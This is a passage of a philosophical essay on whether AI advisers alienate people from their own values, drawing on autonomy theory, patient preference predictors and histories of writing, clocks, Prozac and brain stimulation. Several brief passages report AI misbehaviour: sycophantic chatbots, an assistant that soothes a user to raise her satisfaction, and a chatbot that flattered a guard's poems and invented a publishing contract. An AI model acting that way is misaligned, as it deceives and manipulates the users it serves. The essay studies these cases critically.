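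Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to be neutral between ethical theories, which may be impossible. In their design, it asks users for an ultimate criterion that makes all their judgements coherent. But many people think that loyalty and fairness are separate values and that no further standard ranks them. An assistant that treated this as a mistake would take a side in a philosophical dispute. It could also influence Lena by asking about her pension before asking about her patients. A chatbot prone to sycophancy would instead accept answers that Socrates would have challenged.

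An experiment on group discussions gives some evidence about machines that question people. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior member, assigned at random. The groups discussed questions such as whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, a language model joined in every eight turns to challenge the emerging consensus, mainly by asking questions. In another, the junior member could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

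The challenges made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. The private channel increased the juniors' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied, although Lee and colleagues had expected it to protect them. The juniors may have felt this way because they heard their own objections as someone else's, which is close to Crawford's worry about the wedding toast.

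These results suggest that a machine can ease social pressure by being the one to disagree. But people can be satisfied with a discussion and still go along with a decision they don't believe in. The experiment compared the AI with a baseline condition, not with an AI that recommended an answer, so it doesn't show whether people benefit more from questions than from answers. A direct test of Lara and Deckers's claim would give some people an assistant that asks questions and others one that gives answers, then take both away and measure how well each group decides alone.

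### Predicting what patients would want

Some people can't answer questions about their values at all. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Where the law and medical ethics give priority to individual choice, relatives should choose as the patient would have chosen, but they often don't know what the patient would have wanted.

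The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to help them. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various conditions, and record details such as age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would then use the correlations between these details and the answers to predict what a particular patient would want. If most young women from S's background would refuse tube feeding, it would predict that she would too. Dahlia, the doctor in Karlan's example, consulted a program much like this. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* gives the common objection that decisions about a patient should reflect her own values rather than those of people who resemble her.

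Earp and colleagues accept that this objection has some force, and propose a personalised version. They would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, blog posts and answers to questionnaires. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how much she would want her family involved, and how sure she would be. For S, it might predict that she would want to continue, even if most women like her would not.

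It is unclear whether this would predict a patient's choices better than a relative could. Earp and colleagues say that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it isn't clear which treatment is medically best. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies in which relatives' predictions agreed with patients' choices between 33 and 100 per cent of the time, with a median of 71 per cent. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that another team's early prototype reached up to 70.6 per cent, which its developers considered at least as good as typical estimates for relatives. Studies that ask different questions aren't strictly comparable, but these figures don't suggest that AI is much more accurate than relatives yet.

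Several critics doubt that the data would represent the real person, because people edit how they present their lives on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that the model could use other sources, and that some people express themselves more freely online than face to face. They add that people also try to look good when they discuss their wishes with a doctor. This seems a fair answer, since the critics object to particular data and not to prediction itself.

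*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* objects that a prediction is an inference from patterns, so it differs in kind from a preference that a patient has formed, reflected on and authorised others to use. Even a perfectly accurate model couldn't turn S's emails into a decision by S. But her husband's guess wouldn't be her decision either, and she can no longer make one. Moran's argument is therefore weaker here than in Nadia's case, because Nadia could still deliberate. Those deciding for S can only try to make the best guess, and Earp and colleagues would normally use the predictor alongside her relatives' judgement.

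The relatives may welcome it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

The objection about authorisation would be much weaker if people used the predictor earlier. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that the predictor could draft an advance directive while a person is still well. She would read, correct and approve the draft. She might notice that it had her refusing a ventilator and realise that she would accept one for long enough to see her daughter graduate. The prediction would then have helped her form a preference of her own, provided she read the draft with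 some care.

### Tools and other people as part of the self

Defenders of AI advisers can also use the extended mind thesis to deny that using an adviser counts as outsourcing. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the thesis in "The Extended Mind" (1998), where they imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers thought the notebook did for Otto what memory did for Inga, so even before he looked, he too believed that the museum was on 53rd Street.

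Clark and Chalmers thought that something a person consults is part of their mind only under certain conditions. In their example, Otto relies on his notebook constantly, can easily get at its contents and trusts them automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they were unsure whether this was necessary. An assistant that stored a woman's notes on what she had promised and what mattered to her could meet all these conditions. New advice from the same assistant would not meet the last one, because she would not have considered it before. Without that condition, the argument has the odd implication that the more uncritically she trusted the assistant, the better its advice would qualify as her own thought.

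Another problem with using the extended mind to answer worries about alienation is that something can be part of a person's mind and still be alien to them. Frankfurt's addict is alienated from his own craving, and Moran's man from his own fear of moths. Even if an assistant were part of its user's mind, she might not endorse what it contributed. If the extended mind argument is right, she also has a stronger complaint against the company that runs the assistant. A stranger who altered Otto's notebook would be interfering with Otto's memory, and a company that quietly changed how the assistant advised her might be doing something similar.

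Feminist philosophers, including Jennifer Nedelsky, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, developed relational accounts of autonomy as a criticism of the ideal of the self-sufficient individual. They question whether people are most themselves when nobody influences them. Children learn to reflect because adults talk to them and take their answers seriously, and adults still need people who will listen and disagree. Brown takes a similar view of authenticity, saying that friends and relatives are a crucial source of self-knowledge. If everyone's values develop with the help of others, the fact that an AI adviser helped form someone's values is not by itself a sufficient objection to it.

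But on relational accounts, bad relationships can also damage autonomy. Marina Oshana, for example, argued that a woman who lives under her husband's control lacks autonomy, even if she sincerely endorses the arrangement, because she has too little power over her own life. On an account like hers, it matters whether people can question an AI system, refuse its advice and do without it. A widow whose AI assistant encourages her to ring her sister about a difficult decision still has someone else to talk it over with. If she has stopped ringing her sister because the assistant is easier to talk to, she may be just as content with its advice, but she has fewer people who could tell her it was wrong.

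## The view that tools have always remade people's values

People had notebooks, friends and priests to help them think long before they had AI advisers. Some historians and philosophers go further and hold that people have never had values that tools didn't help to form. A woman who prides herself on being punctual, and who keeps a diary to find out what she thinks, owes both habits to inventions. If she worries that an AI assistant will come between her and her real self, a sceptic can reply that clocks and paper helped to form that self.

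Sceptics usually add that each generation mistakes change for loss. People who grew up before a new tool notice what it takes away, while those who grow up with it hardly notice it. This is a separate claim, because some changes might be real losses even if technology has shaped everyone's values. The histories of writing, the clock, antidepressants and brain stimulation support the claim that tools have always remade people's values better than they support this one.

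### Writing

In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invents letters and recommends them to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that letters will weaken memory, because people will trust "external characters which are no part of themselves" and stop practising it. He adds that people will seem wise when they are mostly ignorant. Socrates himself objects that readers who question a piece of writing get the same answer every time, and that there is no way to restrict it to the right readers.

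Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, noticed that people made such complaints about later inventions too. In *Writing Is a Technology That Restructures Thought* (Ong, 1986), he quotes Hieronimo Squarciafico, who promoted the printing of the Latin classics but argued in 1477 that "abundance of books makes men less studious". In Ong's own time, parents feared that pocket calculators would weaken children's minds. Plato made his case against writing in writing, and Ong believed that only someone whose mind writing had already changed could produce Plato's long chains of analysis.

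Ong suggests trying to think of the word "nevertheless" for two minutes without picturing any letters. He says literate people can't do it, whereas someone who had never encountered writing would think only of the sounds. In his view, literate people have absorbed writing so deeply that they can hardly separate it from themselves.

Writing may also have changed how people describe themselves. In the early 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria, whose reports Ong relies on, interviewed villagers in Soviet Central Asia. When he asked people who couldn't read to define a tree, one asked why he should, since everyone knows what a tree is. Asked about his own character, one man told Luria to ask other people, who would be able to say. Villagers with some education more readily named their own strengths and faults.

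But those villagers differed from their neighbours in more than literacy. They had been to classes, and many worked on the new collective farms, where members discussed their performance at meetings. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tried to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia, many of whom learn a local script outside school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that knowing this script went with particular skills, such as giving clear instructions for a game, but with few of the general differences in reasoning that they found in people who had been to school. This counts against the strongest versions of Ong's thesis, though Ong warned against crediting writing with every change that followed it.

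He also says that writing alienates thought from speech, but that "Alienation from a natural milieu can be good for us", because people need distance as well as closeness to understand something. Much like Gilabert, he uses "alienation" for a separation that may be good or bad, so he can accept much of what Thamus predicted without regretting it. Thamus was probably right that people would memorise less, but he didn't foresee that writing could also help them recognise what they want, as when a woman rereads ten years of her diary and discovers that she had wanted the same thing all along.

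### The clock

Before clocks were common, people often told the time by what they were doing. *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (Thompson, 1967) reports that people in Madagascar might call half an hour "a rice-cooking". On the Aran Islands, off Ireland, the writer J. M. Synge lodged with an old woman who told the time by the shadow of a doorpost. She could do this only when the wind came from the north and the south door was open. On other days she often made his tea at three o'clock instead of six.

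People who live like this work for as long as the task takes and don't sharply separate work from the rest of life. Thompson thought this changed when employers began to pay for workers' time, because an employer who has bought a day wants none of it wasted. Time was now "not passed but spent". Around 1700 the owner of the Crowley ironworks drew up a legal code of more than 100,000 words for his workers. They owed him thirteen and a half hours a day, after deductions for things like "playing, sleeping, smoaking, singing". A warden kept the official timepiece locked up so that nobody could alter it.

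Preachers and teachers presented the same discipline as a virtue. The Puritan minister Richard Baxter told his readers to treat every minute as precious, and Methodist Sunday schools in York fined teachers who came late. Thompson argues that many English workers eventually internalized this discipline and felt an urgency about time that their great-grandparents had not.

Thompson's sources are better evidence of what employers and preachers wanted than of what workers felt. He says there is no way to quantify the time-sense of one worker, let alone a million. He relies partly on observers in the 1830s and 1840s who thought English workers had more regular habits than Irish ones, and those observers may have been repeating a prejudice. Birth (2022), in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time*, argues that Thompson's picture is incomplete, in part because he misunderstood how pre-industrial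 societies thought about time.

If Thompson is broadly right, the sceptic can point out that millions of people now sincerely value punctuality. But Thompson didn't think critics of this change had merely mistaken it for a loss. He wrote that "values stand to be lost as well as gained", and he described how some employers used clocks against their workers. Masters in Dundee put factory clocks forward in the morning and back at night. At another mill, the master took a workman's watch because the man had told the others the time.

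The first generation of factory workers learned from their masters that time mattered, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for extra overtime pay. By then, Thompson says, they had accepted their employers' categories and were fighting within them. Thinking of time as money helped them defend themselves, but they had also lost an older way of thinking about their days, which most of them knew only as idleness.

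### Antidepressants

Doctors can ask patients how a treatment has changed them, whereas nobody can interview the first people who learned to read. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, who had survived a hard childhood, helped to raise her younger siblings and done well in business. But she was depressed and kept getting involved with married men who treated her badly. An older antidepressant relieved the depression. Kramer then tried Prozac, hoping for a fuller recovery, and within weeks she was more at ease with people than she had ever been. Some months after she stopped taking it, she told Kramer, "I'm not myself," and he wondered who she had been in the years before Prozac, if not herself.

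Tess was off Prozac when she said she wasn't herself. Her case therefore doesn't fit well with the suspicion that patients approve of the drug only because it changed what they approve of, as the feed did to the reader who came to admire angry people. But she may just have missed feeling well and said so in the most natural words.

The philosopher and physician Carl Elliott was unconvinced by such reports. In "The Tyranny of Happiness" (1998), he argued that it would be worrying if Prozac changed his personality, even for the better, because the new personality wouldn't be his. He also imagined a suburban accountant who looks at his lawnmower and his house and asks whether this is all there is. Prozac might stop him from asking. But Elliott argued that some people feel alienated because something is wrong with their lives, which makes their unhappiness reasonable. If the accountant is one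 of them, the drug could remove his subjective alienation without changing his objective alienation.

David DeGrazia replied in "Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation" (2000). His example is Marina, a healthy woman who wants to be more outgoing and confident and would rather take Prozac than spend years in psychotherapy. DeGrazia thinks Elliott treats the self as something given, which a person can only discover and be faithful to. He thinks people partly create themselves, so if Marina has thought about who she wants to be and the project is her own, the result can be authentic even though a drug helped. Few people would call her new confidence alien if she had gained it by joining a theatre group.

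DeGrazia better explains Tess, who recognised herself in traits she had never had before. Elliott's accountant is harder for DeGrazia to explain. The problem there doesn't depend on whether a pill made the man content, since a holiday that put the question out of his mind would leave his life just as empty. DeGrazia also requires that the person choose the change. Suppose an AI assistant gradually made Marina more outgoing, without her asking, through the invitations it suggested and the replies it drafted. She might end up with exactly the traits she would have chosen, but DeGrazia's defence of self-creation wouldn't apply to her in the same way.

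Kramer's evidence came from his own patients, and he had no comparison group. Tony Tang and colleagues published a better test in 2009, in which 240 adults with major depression received paroxetine (a drug similar to Prozac), a placebo, or cognitive therapy. On questionnaires, patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, as patients on placebo whose depression had improved equally. This suggests that such drugs can change personality as well as mood, but we can't tell from these results whether the patients felt more or less like themselves.

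### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a particular part of the brain. Many people with Parkinson's disease have it to control their movements. For a study published in 2006, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 such patients before the operation and again 18 to 24 months afterwards. Their movement had improved markedly, but 19 reported feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves. One patient felt like "an electric doll". Ethicists have cited the study ever since because it seems to show a machine estranging people from themselves while working as intended.

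Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, object that ethicists have turned a few such findings into an unchallenged story. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, which discusses their results, only 21 of 64 papers identified personality changes after deep brain stimulation, and Gilbert and colleagues judged that only eight of those offered significant evidence. Exaggerating the risk could frighten a patient into refusing an operation that would let him walk.

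Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that ethicists should fit their claims to the evidence, but doubt that the trials Gilbert and colleagues want would settle whether stimulation directly causes such changes. Other things could also make a patient feel unlike himself after the operation. Doctors usually reduce his medication, his disease continues to progress, and if he has depended on his wife for ten years, he may suddenly not need her help. Researchers could switch the device off for a day without telling him, but a test that short would miss an effect that took months to develop.

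Researchers also disagree about what counts as a personality change. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review, says that there is still no single accepted definition of personality. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, reports that some patients develop hypersexuality and others become apathetic. One study might record apathy as a change of personality and another as a side effect. Pugh thinks that the significance of a change depends partly on how patients understand themselves, and he discusses a distinction between "deteriorative" and "restorative" estrangement. A man who has lost interest in his friends may feel the first kind, and someone who can suddenly travel again after years at home may feel the second.

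Other patients say that the treatment made them feel more like themselves. *Becoming more oneself?* (2017) reports interviews with 18people being treated with deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, most of whom felt that the changes in them had made them more themselves. Participants in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021) likewise said that they could again identify with the people they had been before the disease. One man cheerfully called himself a cyborg, and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

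The sceptic can use these patients to show that an influence isn't alien just because it comes from a machine inside someone's head. But unlike an older generation complaining about the young, the patients in Schüpbach's study who felt strange to themselves were comparing two periods of their own lives, and some missed the earlier one.

### How tools change what people see and value

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek explains such effects with a theory he calls technological mediation, which holds that a technology helps to shape both how the world appears to people and how they act in it. His paper "Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality" (2008) describes how looking at a scan affects expectant parents.

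The ultrasound screen shows the fetus much larger than it is and without the woman carrying it, so it appears as a separate individual and she becomes its surroundings. The scan also lets a doctor measure the fluid at the back of the neck to help estimate the chance of Down's syndrome, so the fetus can become a patient before it is born. The parents then have to decide whether to have further tests and perhaps whether to end the pregnancy. They can refuse the scan, but refusing is now a decision too, and someone may ask them to justify it.

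A woman who thought of pregnancy as something to accept may find that she has a view about acceptable risk. On Verbeek's account, it would be a mistake to look for her true values in what she would have valued without any technology. He follows Michel Foucault in treating freedom as something people exercise in how they deal with the influences that form them. She could, for example, agree to a scan that dates the pregnancy and ask the doctor not to measure the fetus's neck.

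Tsjalling Swierstra uses the term "technomoral change" for the way technology and morality alter each other. The contraceptive pill is a standard example. It made it easier to have sex without having children, which weakened one of the reasons people had given against sex outside marriage. Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink (2009) applied the idea to a hypothetical pill against obesity. They thought future inventions shouldn't be judged only by present moral standards, because the inventions might change those standards. An obesity pill might lead people to blame anyone who stayed fat, or to stop thinking of thinness as an achievement.

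John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra (2023), in "Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change", distinguish six ways in which this happens. All six can be found in Verbeek's example:

- The technology adds options: parents can end a pregnancy because of what a scan finds.
- It changes the costs of a decision: they can learn about some conditions without a risky procedure.
- It makes new relationships possible: a father can feel attached to a child he has seen only on a screen.
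- It changes what people expect within a relationship: relatives may expect a pregnant woman to have every test.
- It shifts power: the doctor who reads the image knows something about her body that she can't feel.
- It changes perception: parents see an individual with a face.

These theories explain how a tool can affect people's values without anyone intending it to, and they make it hard to believe in a self that exists before all technology. They don't show which changes we should welcome. Scans may have made some fathers more loving and some pregnancies more anxious, and both are technomoral change. People will also judge the results using values the technology has influenced, so it is unclear how much their later endorsement proves.

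### Heidegger on technology

Martin Heidegger agreed that technology isn't a neutral instrument, but he drew a much darker conclusion. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), he argued that modern technology is above all a way of seeing everything as stock to be ordered and used, which he called "standing-reserve". An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine and left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. He called this outlook *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing".

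Heidegger thinks people become stock as well. He describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works for the timber industry, whether he knows it or not. The industry needs cellulose to make paper for newspapers and magazines, which supply the public with opinions to swallow. The forester and the readers are both part of the supply. Heidegger also mentions the phrase "human resources", which was less familiar then.

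If Heidegger is right, the sceptic misses something important by treating all tools alike. A windmill turns when the wind blows, but a power station extracts energy that people can store and send elsewhere. Heidegger's criticism doesn't assume a self untouched by tools. He thought people could see things in several ways and were in danger of losing all but one. They wouldn't notice the loss, because they would consider only what they could order and measure.

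Verbeek objects that Heidegger treats modern technology as a single force and so can't distinguish between devices. Ultrasound turns the fetus into a set of measurements, but families put the same picture on the fridge, and a grandmother may cry when she sees it. People also treated each other as stock long before power stations. Aristotle called a slave a living tool, and in 1641 the Yorkshire farmer Henry Best, whom Thompson quotes, described his fields by the number of "dayworkes" they would take to mow. Heidegger could accept the example of Best, because he thought the modern outlook was older than modern machines. But the more such examples he can accept, the harder it is to say what would count against him. His essay works best as a warning about seeing people and things as stock, which a particular AI system may or may not encourage.

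### Whether AI is different

Critics of AI can accept all this history and still deny that it applies to AI. They usually point to four differences: AI adapts to each user, it answers in language, a few firms run it for their own purposes, and it has spread very fast.

Earlier media couldn't adapt to each person. Socrates complained that a text always says the same thing, whoever reads it, and this remained true of print and broadcasting. A newspaper could aim at farmers or at bankers, but every farmer read the same page. A chatbot can give two farmers different answers because of what each told it last week. People have always adapted to each other this way, and a good priest or salesman does it well, but a medium that can do it for millions of people at once is new.

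Tools that answer in language are nearly as new. In 1986 Ong wrote that a computer offers no resistance except what its programmers have built into it, which he thought made computers as passive as books. But the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described his program ELIZA in 1966. It mostly turned users' own words into questions, and his secretary, who knew how little it did, still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Programs that answer well change the sceptic's comparison. A reader can usually tell an author's opinions from her own, because the book stays the same while she argues with it. If an assistant picks up her vocabulary and revises its advice until she stops objecting, she may find it harder to tell which of the thoughts were hers. But she could also learn more from something that replies, which was why Socrates preferred conversation to writing.

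Control by a few firms is an old problem. The owner of the Crowley ironworks controlled its only official clock, a drug company sold Prozac for profit, and in many countries one or two broadcasters once supplied all the television. In Ong's view, software already put the programmer's mind between people and what they wanted to know. The critics are right that AI shares this problem, and it may be worse in one respect. A company can change how an assistant advises all its users overnight, which a publisher can't do with books it has already sold, and few users would be able to tell.

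AI has spread faster than most earlier technologies, but this is a difference of degree. Writing is less than 6,000 years old, and Ong cites an estimate that only about 78 of some 4,000 living languages have a literature. English towns had public clocks from the fourteenth century, but four hundred years later few labourers could afford a good watch. Radio, television and Prozac each became part of ordinary life within a decade or two. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within three years hundreds of millions of people were using it every week. This speed matters because, on Thompson's account, factory workers took three generations to learn how to bargain over working time, and people who have had a technology for four years may not yet know what to bargain over.

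The critics are right about adaptation and conversation, and partly right about the other two. The sceptic can fairly reply that every important tool was unlike the ones before it, and that writing must have seemed at least as strange to people who had only ever heard words, so novelty alone proves little. But the sceptic's case depends on people having come to terms with earlier tools, and they often did so in ways that AI may make harder. Workers who suspected the factory clock could check it against a watch or the church clock, which is presumably why some masters didn't want them to carry watches. Lena, in variant C, could compare her job score with another company's. If the two disagreed, a third score wouldn't show her which was right, because there is no correct score for a job in the way that there is a correct time. She would have to ask herself what she wanted from her work, which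 she has got out of the habit of doing.

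## How to tell an alien value from one that has merely changed

If Lena did ask herself what she wanted from her work, she might find that she sincerely wanted a high score. That alone wouldn't make the value alien to her. Education, love and argument all change what people care about, and nobody calls a woman alienated because a teacher got her interested in chemistry. Critics of AI therefore need a way to tell which changes alienate people.

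One could judge a changed value by what the person thought of it before the change, what she thinks of it now, or what she would think of it if she knew how the change came about. One could also ask what she would have valued if nothing had influenced her.

### The earlier self's approval

A person's earlier self has an advantage as a judge of her later values, because an influence can't have corrupted her before it began. People sometimes rely on this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune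 and tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals.

But an earlier self can be wrong. A boy whose family has taught him to despise foreigners may dread becoming a man who would marry one. If he marries one at thirty and is happy, his old dread is not evidence that his new values are alien.

An earlier self may also be ignorant. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes their core preferences. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts tasting durian for the first time, which teaches someone what it is like and how much she values it, with becoming a parent, which also changes who she is. Paul (2019) illustrates the problem with an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. Even if you first learned everything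 a human can about vampires, you still wouldn't know what it is like to be a vampire.

Paul's critics think people can learn more in advance than she allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some idea of what it is like to be a parent. If Harman is right, an earlier self's disapproval counts for more when that self has experienced something similar. Lena had worked for pay and known colleagues who moved for it, so she had a better idea of what to expect than someone considering Dracula's invitation to become a vampire.

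### The later self's approval

The later self knows what the new life is like. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein also appeal to people's own verdicts when they defend "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. They say nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

But an influence can produce the approval along with the change. In another version of Alice's story, her assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she eats badly without guilt and ends up truly satisfied. Sometimes people would approve whichever way they had changed. Parents of a deaf child may have to decide about a cochlear implant before the child is three, and the child may grow up glad to belong to either a hearing community or a deaf one. If the child would approve of either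 outcome, that approval can't show which was better.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because the fox's wants shrink to fit what he can get without his intending it. He contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics did. He also thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, while preferences based on experience, such as a dislike of grapes the fox has actually eaten, tend to last. If the fox wants the grapes again once someone lowers the branch, his dislike was adaptive.

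Suppose a lonely man spends a year talking to a chatbot and concludes that friends are overrated. If he changes his mind as soon as a neighbour invites him to dinner, he was like the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them. But adaptation isn't always a fault. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has adjusted to what she can do, and few people would want her to go on longing for the stage. Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences that people would endorse on reflection, which leaves the question of what reflection has to include.

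### Christman's historical test

Many philosophers think that reflection has to take in a value's history. As Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, puts it, a common view among theorists of autonomy is that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history. John Christman has developed one of the best-known accounts of this kind. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an early version with three conditions, which are roughly these:

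1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended.
2. Her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

This version works poorly for slow changes. People fall in love over a series of coffees and dinners, none of which they would think of resisting, and a feed can change its user's outlook just as gradually. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks instead whether the person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she now reflected on it in light of how it developed. By this he means that she would want to be rid of the trait and feel constrained by it, as if by an outside force.

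His example is a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because she was kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disown the cause on learning this, she isn't autonomous with respect to it. Disliking the history isn't enough to make a value alien, since someone may think her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out.

Christman can therefore criticise some implanted desires that Frankfurt's account accepts. The reader who came to admire angry people might disown that outlook if she learned how her feed had encouraged it. Christman doesn't require everyone to examine their lives, however. According to a review of his later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a person with deep and unquestioned commitments can be autonomous.

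But the reader might learn how the ranking worked and conclude that she was better off for it. People can also disown good values because they are embarrassed by where those values came from. A man who realises that he gave up meat only to impress a woman who has since left him may be embarrassed enough to start eating it again, even though he had come to care about animals. Christman himself discusses Thomas Hardy's Jude, who is in love with his cousin Sue but persuades himself on reflection that he feels only a friend's concern for her, and so becomes estranged from a feeling that was his all along.

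Christman replies that his test doesn't depend on accurate self-knowledge. He wants to know who may speak for citizens when they settle political principles together, and he thinks they should speak for themselves even if they partly misunderstand their own motives. This is a good reason to let Lena speak for herself about her job, but a weaker reason to believe she is right about whether the score has estranged her from her values.

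### What the person would have valued without the influence

The counterfactual test compares what Lena values now with what she would have valued if she had never seen a score. Any difference counts as alien, whether or not anyone approves of it.

The chemistry teacher is a counterexample, because without her the girl might never have cared about science. The test can also miss real manipulation. Suppose a father lies to his daughter for years to make her want to be a doctor, but she would have wanted it anyway. Her ambition passes the test, yet she might well feel estranged from it if she found out about the lies.

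It is also hard to say what "without the influence" means. If Lena hadn't had the score, she would have read salary surveys and talked to friends who had left nursing. The comparison can show that AI made a difference to what she values, but people need another standard to judge that difference.

### Aspiration

Agnes Callard's account of aspiration helps explain why the chemistry teacher seems harmless. An aspirant is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. Someone learning to appreciate wine, for example, can't at first taste what she is meant to appreciate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard thinks an aspirant can still act rationally, on provisional reasons for pursuing a good she understands only dimly. Callard calls these reasons "proleptic". The girl who stays behind after chemistry lessons has such reasons. She can't yet say what is beautiful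 about the subject, but she is working to find out, so the change is partly her own doing.

Callard, like Jaeggi in her account of appropriation, focuses on how a person came to hold a value. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) applies this idea to AI, along with Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life, being converted to it and drifting into it. Ji accepts that a life people drift into may be satisfying and one they opt for may be painful, but he cares about whether they faced the change as theirs to make. Lena never did, because she only wanted a convenient way to compare jobs.

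Aspiration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a value to be one's own. A man who has to nurse his dying father may become gentler without trying to, and his gentleness isn't alien to him. Aspirants also depend on guides, who may mislead them. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them for months, then promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It had invented the contract, and nobody came to the meeting it arranged. The guard's ambition to write may have been his own, but he had false evidence about his progress.

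### When AI has shaped the reflection too

Christman recognised that an influence could affect people's reflection as well as their values. He therefore also requires that nothing distort the reflection in a way that guarantees its result, and he mentions drugs, intimidation and schooling that severely limits people's chances to raise questions. But to apply this to AI, someone has to decide which influences distort reflection and which merely inform it, and that is very close to the question the test was meant to answer.

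Suppose Lena wonders whether the score has changed her for the worse, and asks the assistant that calculates it. The assistant explains accurately how it weighted her ratings, and adds that people's priorities often mature in mid-career. Lena finds this sensible. She now knows how her value arose and still accepts it, so she seems to pass Christman's test. But the assistant supplied both the history and the interpretation, and helped form the habits of thought she used to assess them.

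Asking her to reflect again won't help if the assistant has shaped that reflection as well, and nobody's reflection is free of all influence.

Christman's wording suggests a partial solution. If distortion means fixing the result in advance, we can ask whether Lena's reflection could have gone the other way. She might spend two months without the score and talk to nurses who left the ward and nurses who stayed. If she still wants the high-scoring job, that is evidence that the value is hers, but not proof, because two months may not undo a year's habits. This approach lets people investigate whether anything besides the AI could still change her mind, without requiring reflection that nothing has shaped, which is impossible.

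### Two sets of ratings

Suppose that before she used the score, Lena would have rated life A, on her ward, at 10 and life B, in the high-scoring job, at 2. Afterwards she rates A at 1 and B at 12. Steering her from A to B leaves her 8 points worse off by her earlier ratings but 11 points better off by her later ones.

Saying that Lena is 3 better off, because she gains 11 and loses 8, gives both sets of ratings equal weight. Richard Pettigrew's more careful proposal is roughly that people should weight and combine the values of their past, present and future selves. In a simple version with two sets of ratings, steering Lena to B gives the higher total if the later ratings get more than 8/19 of the weight, or about 42 per cent. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the total makes sense only if both sets of ratings use the same scale. If the score has only led Lena to use bigger numbers,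 her gain of 11 may be smaller than her loss of 8. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats people's future selves like other people.

### Carroll and colleagues' model

Carroll and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what an AI system should aim for when people's ratings can change. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The usual version has one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has several:

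$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

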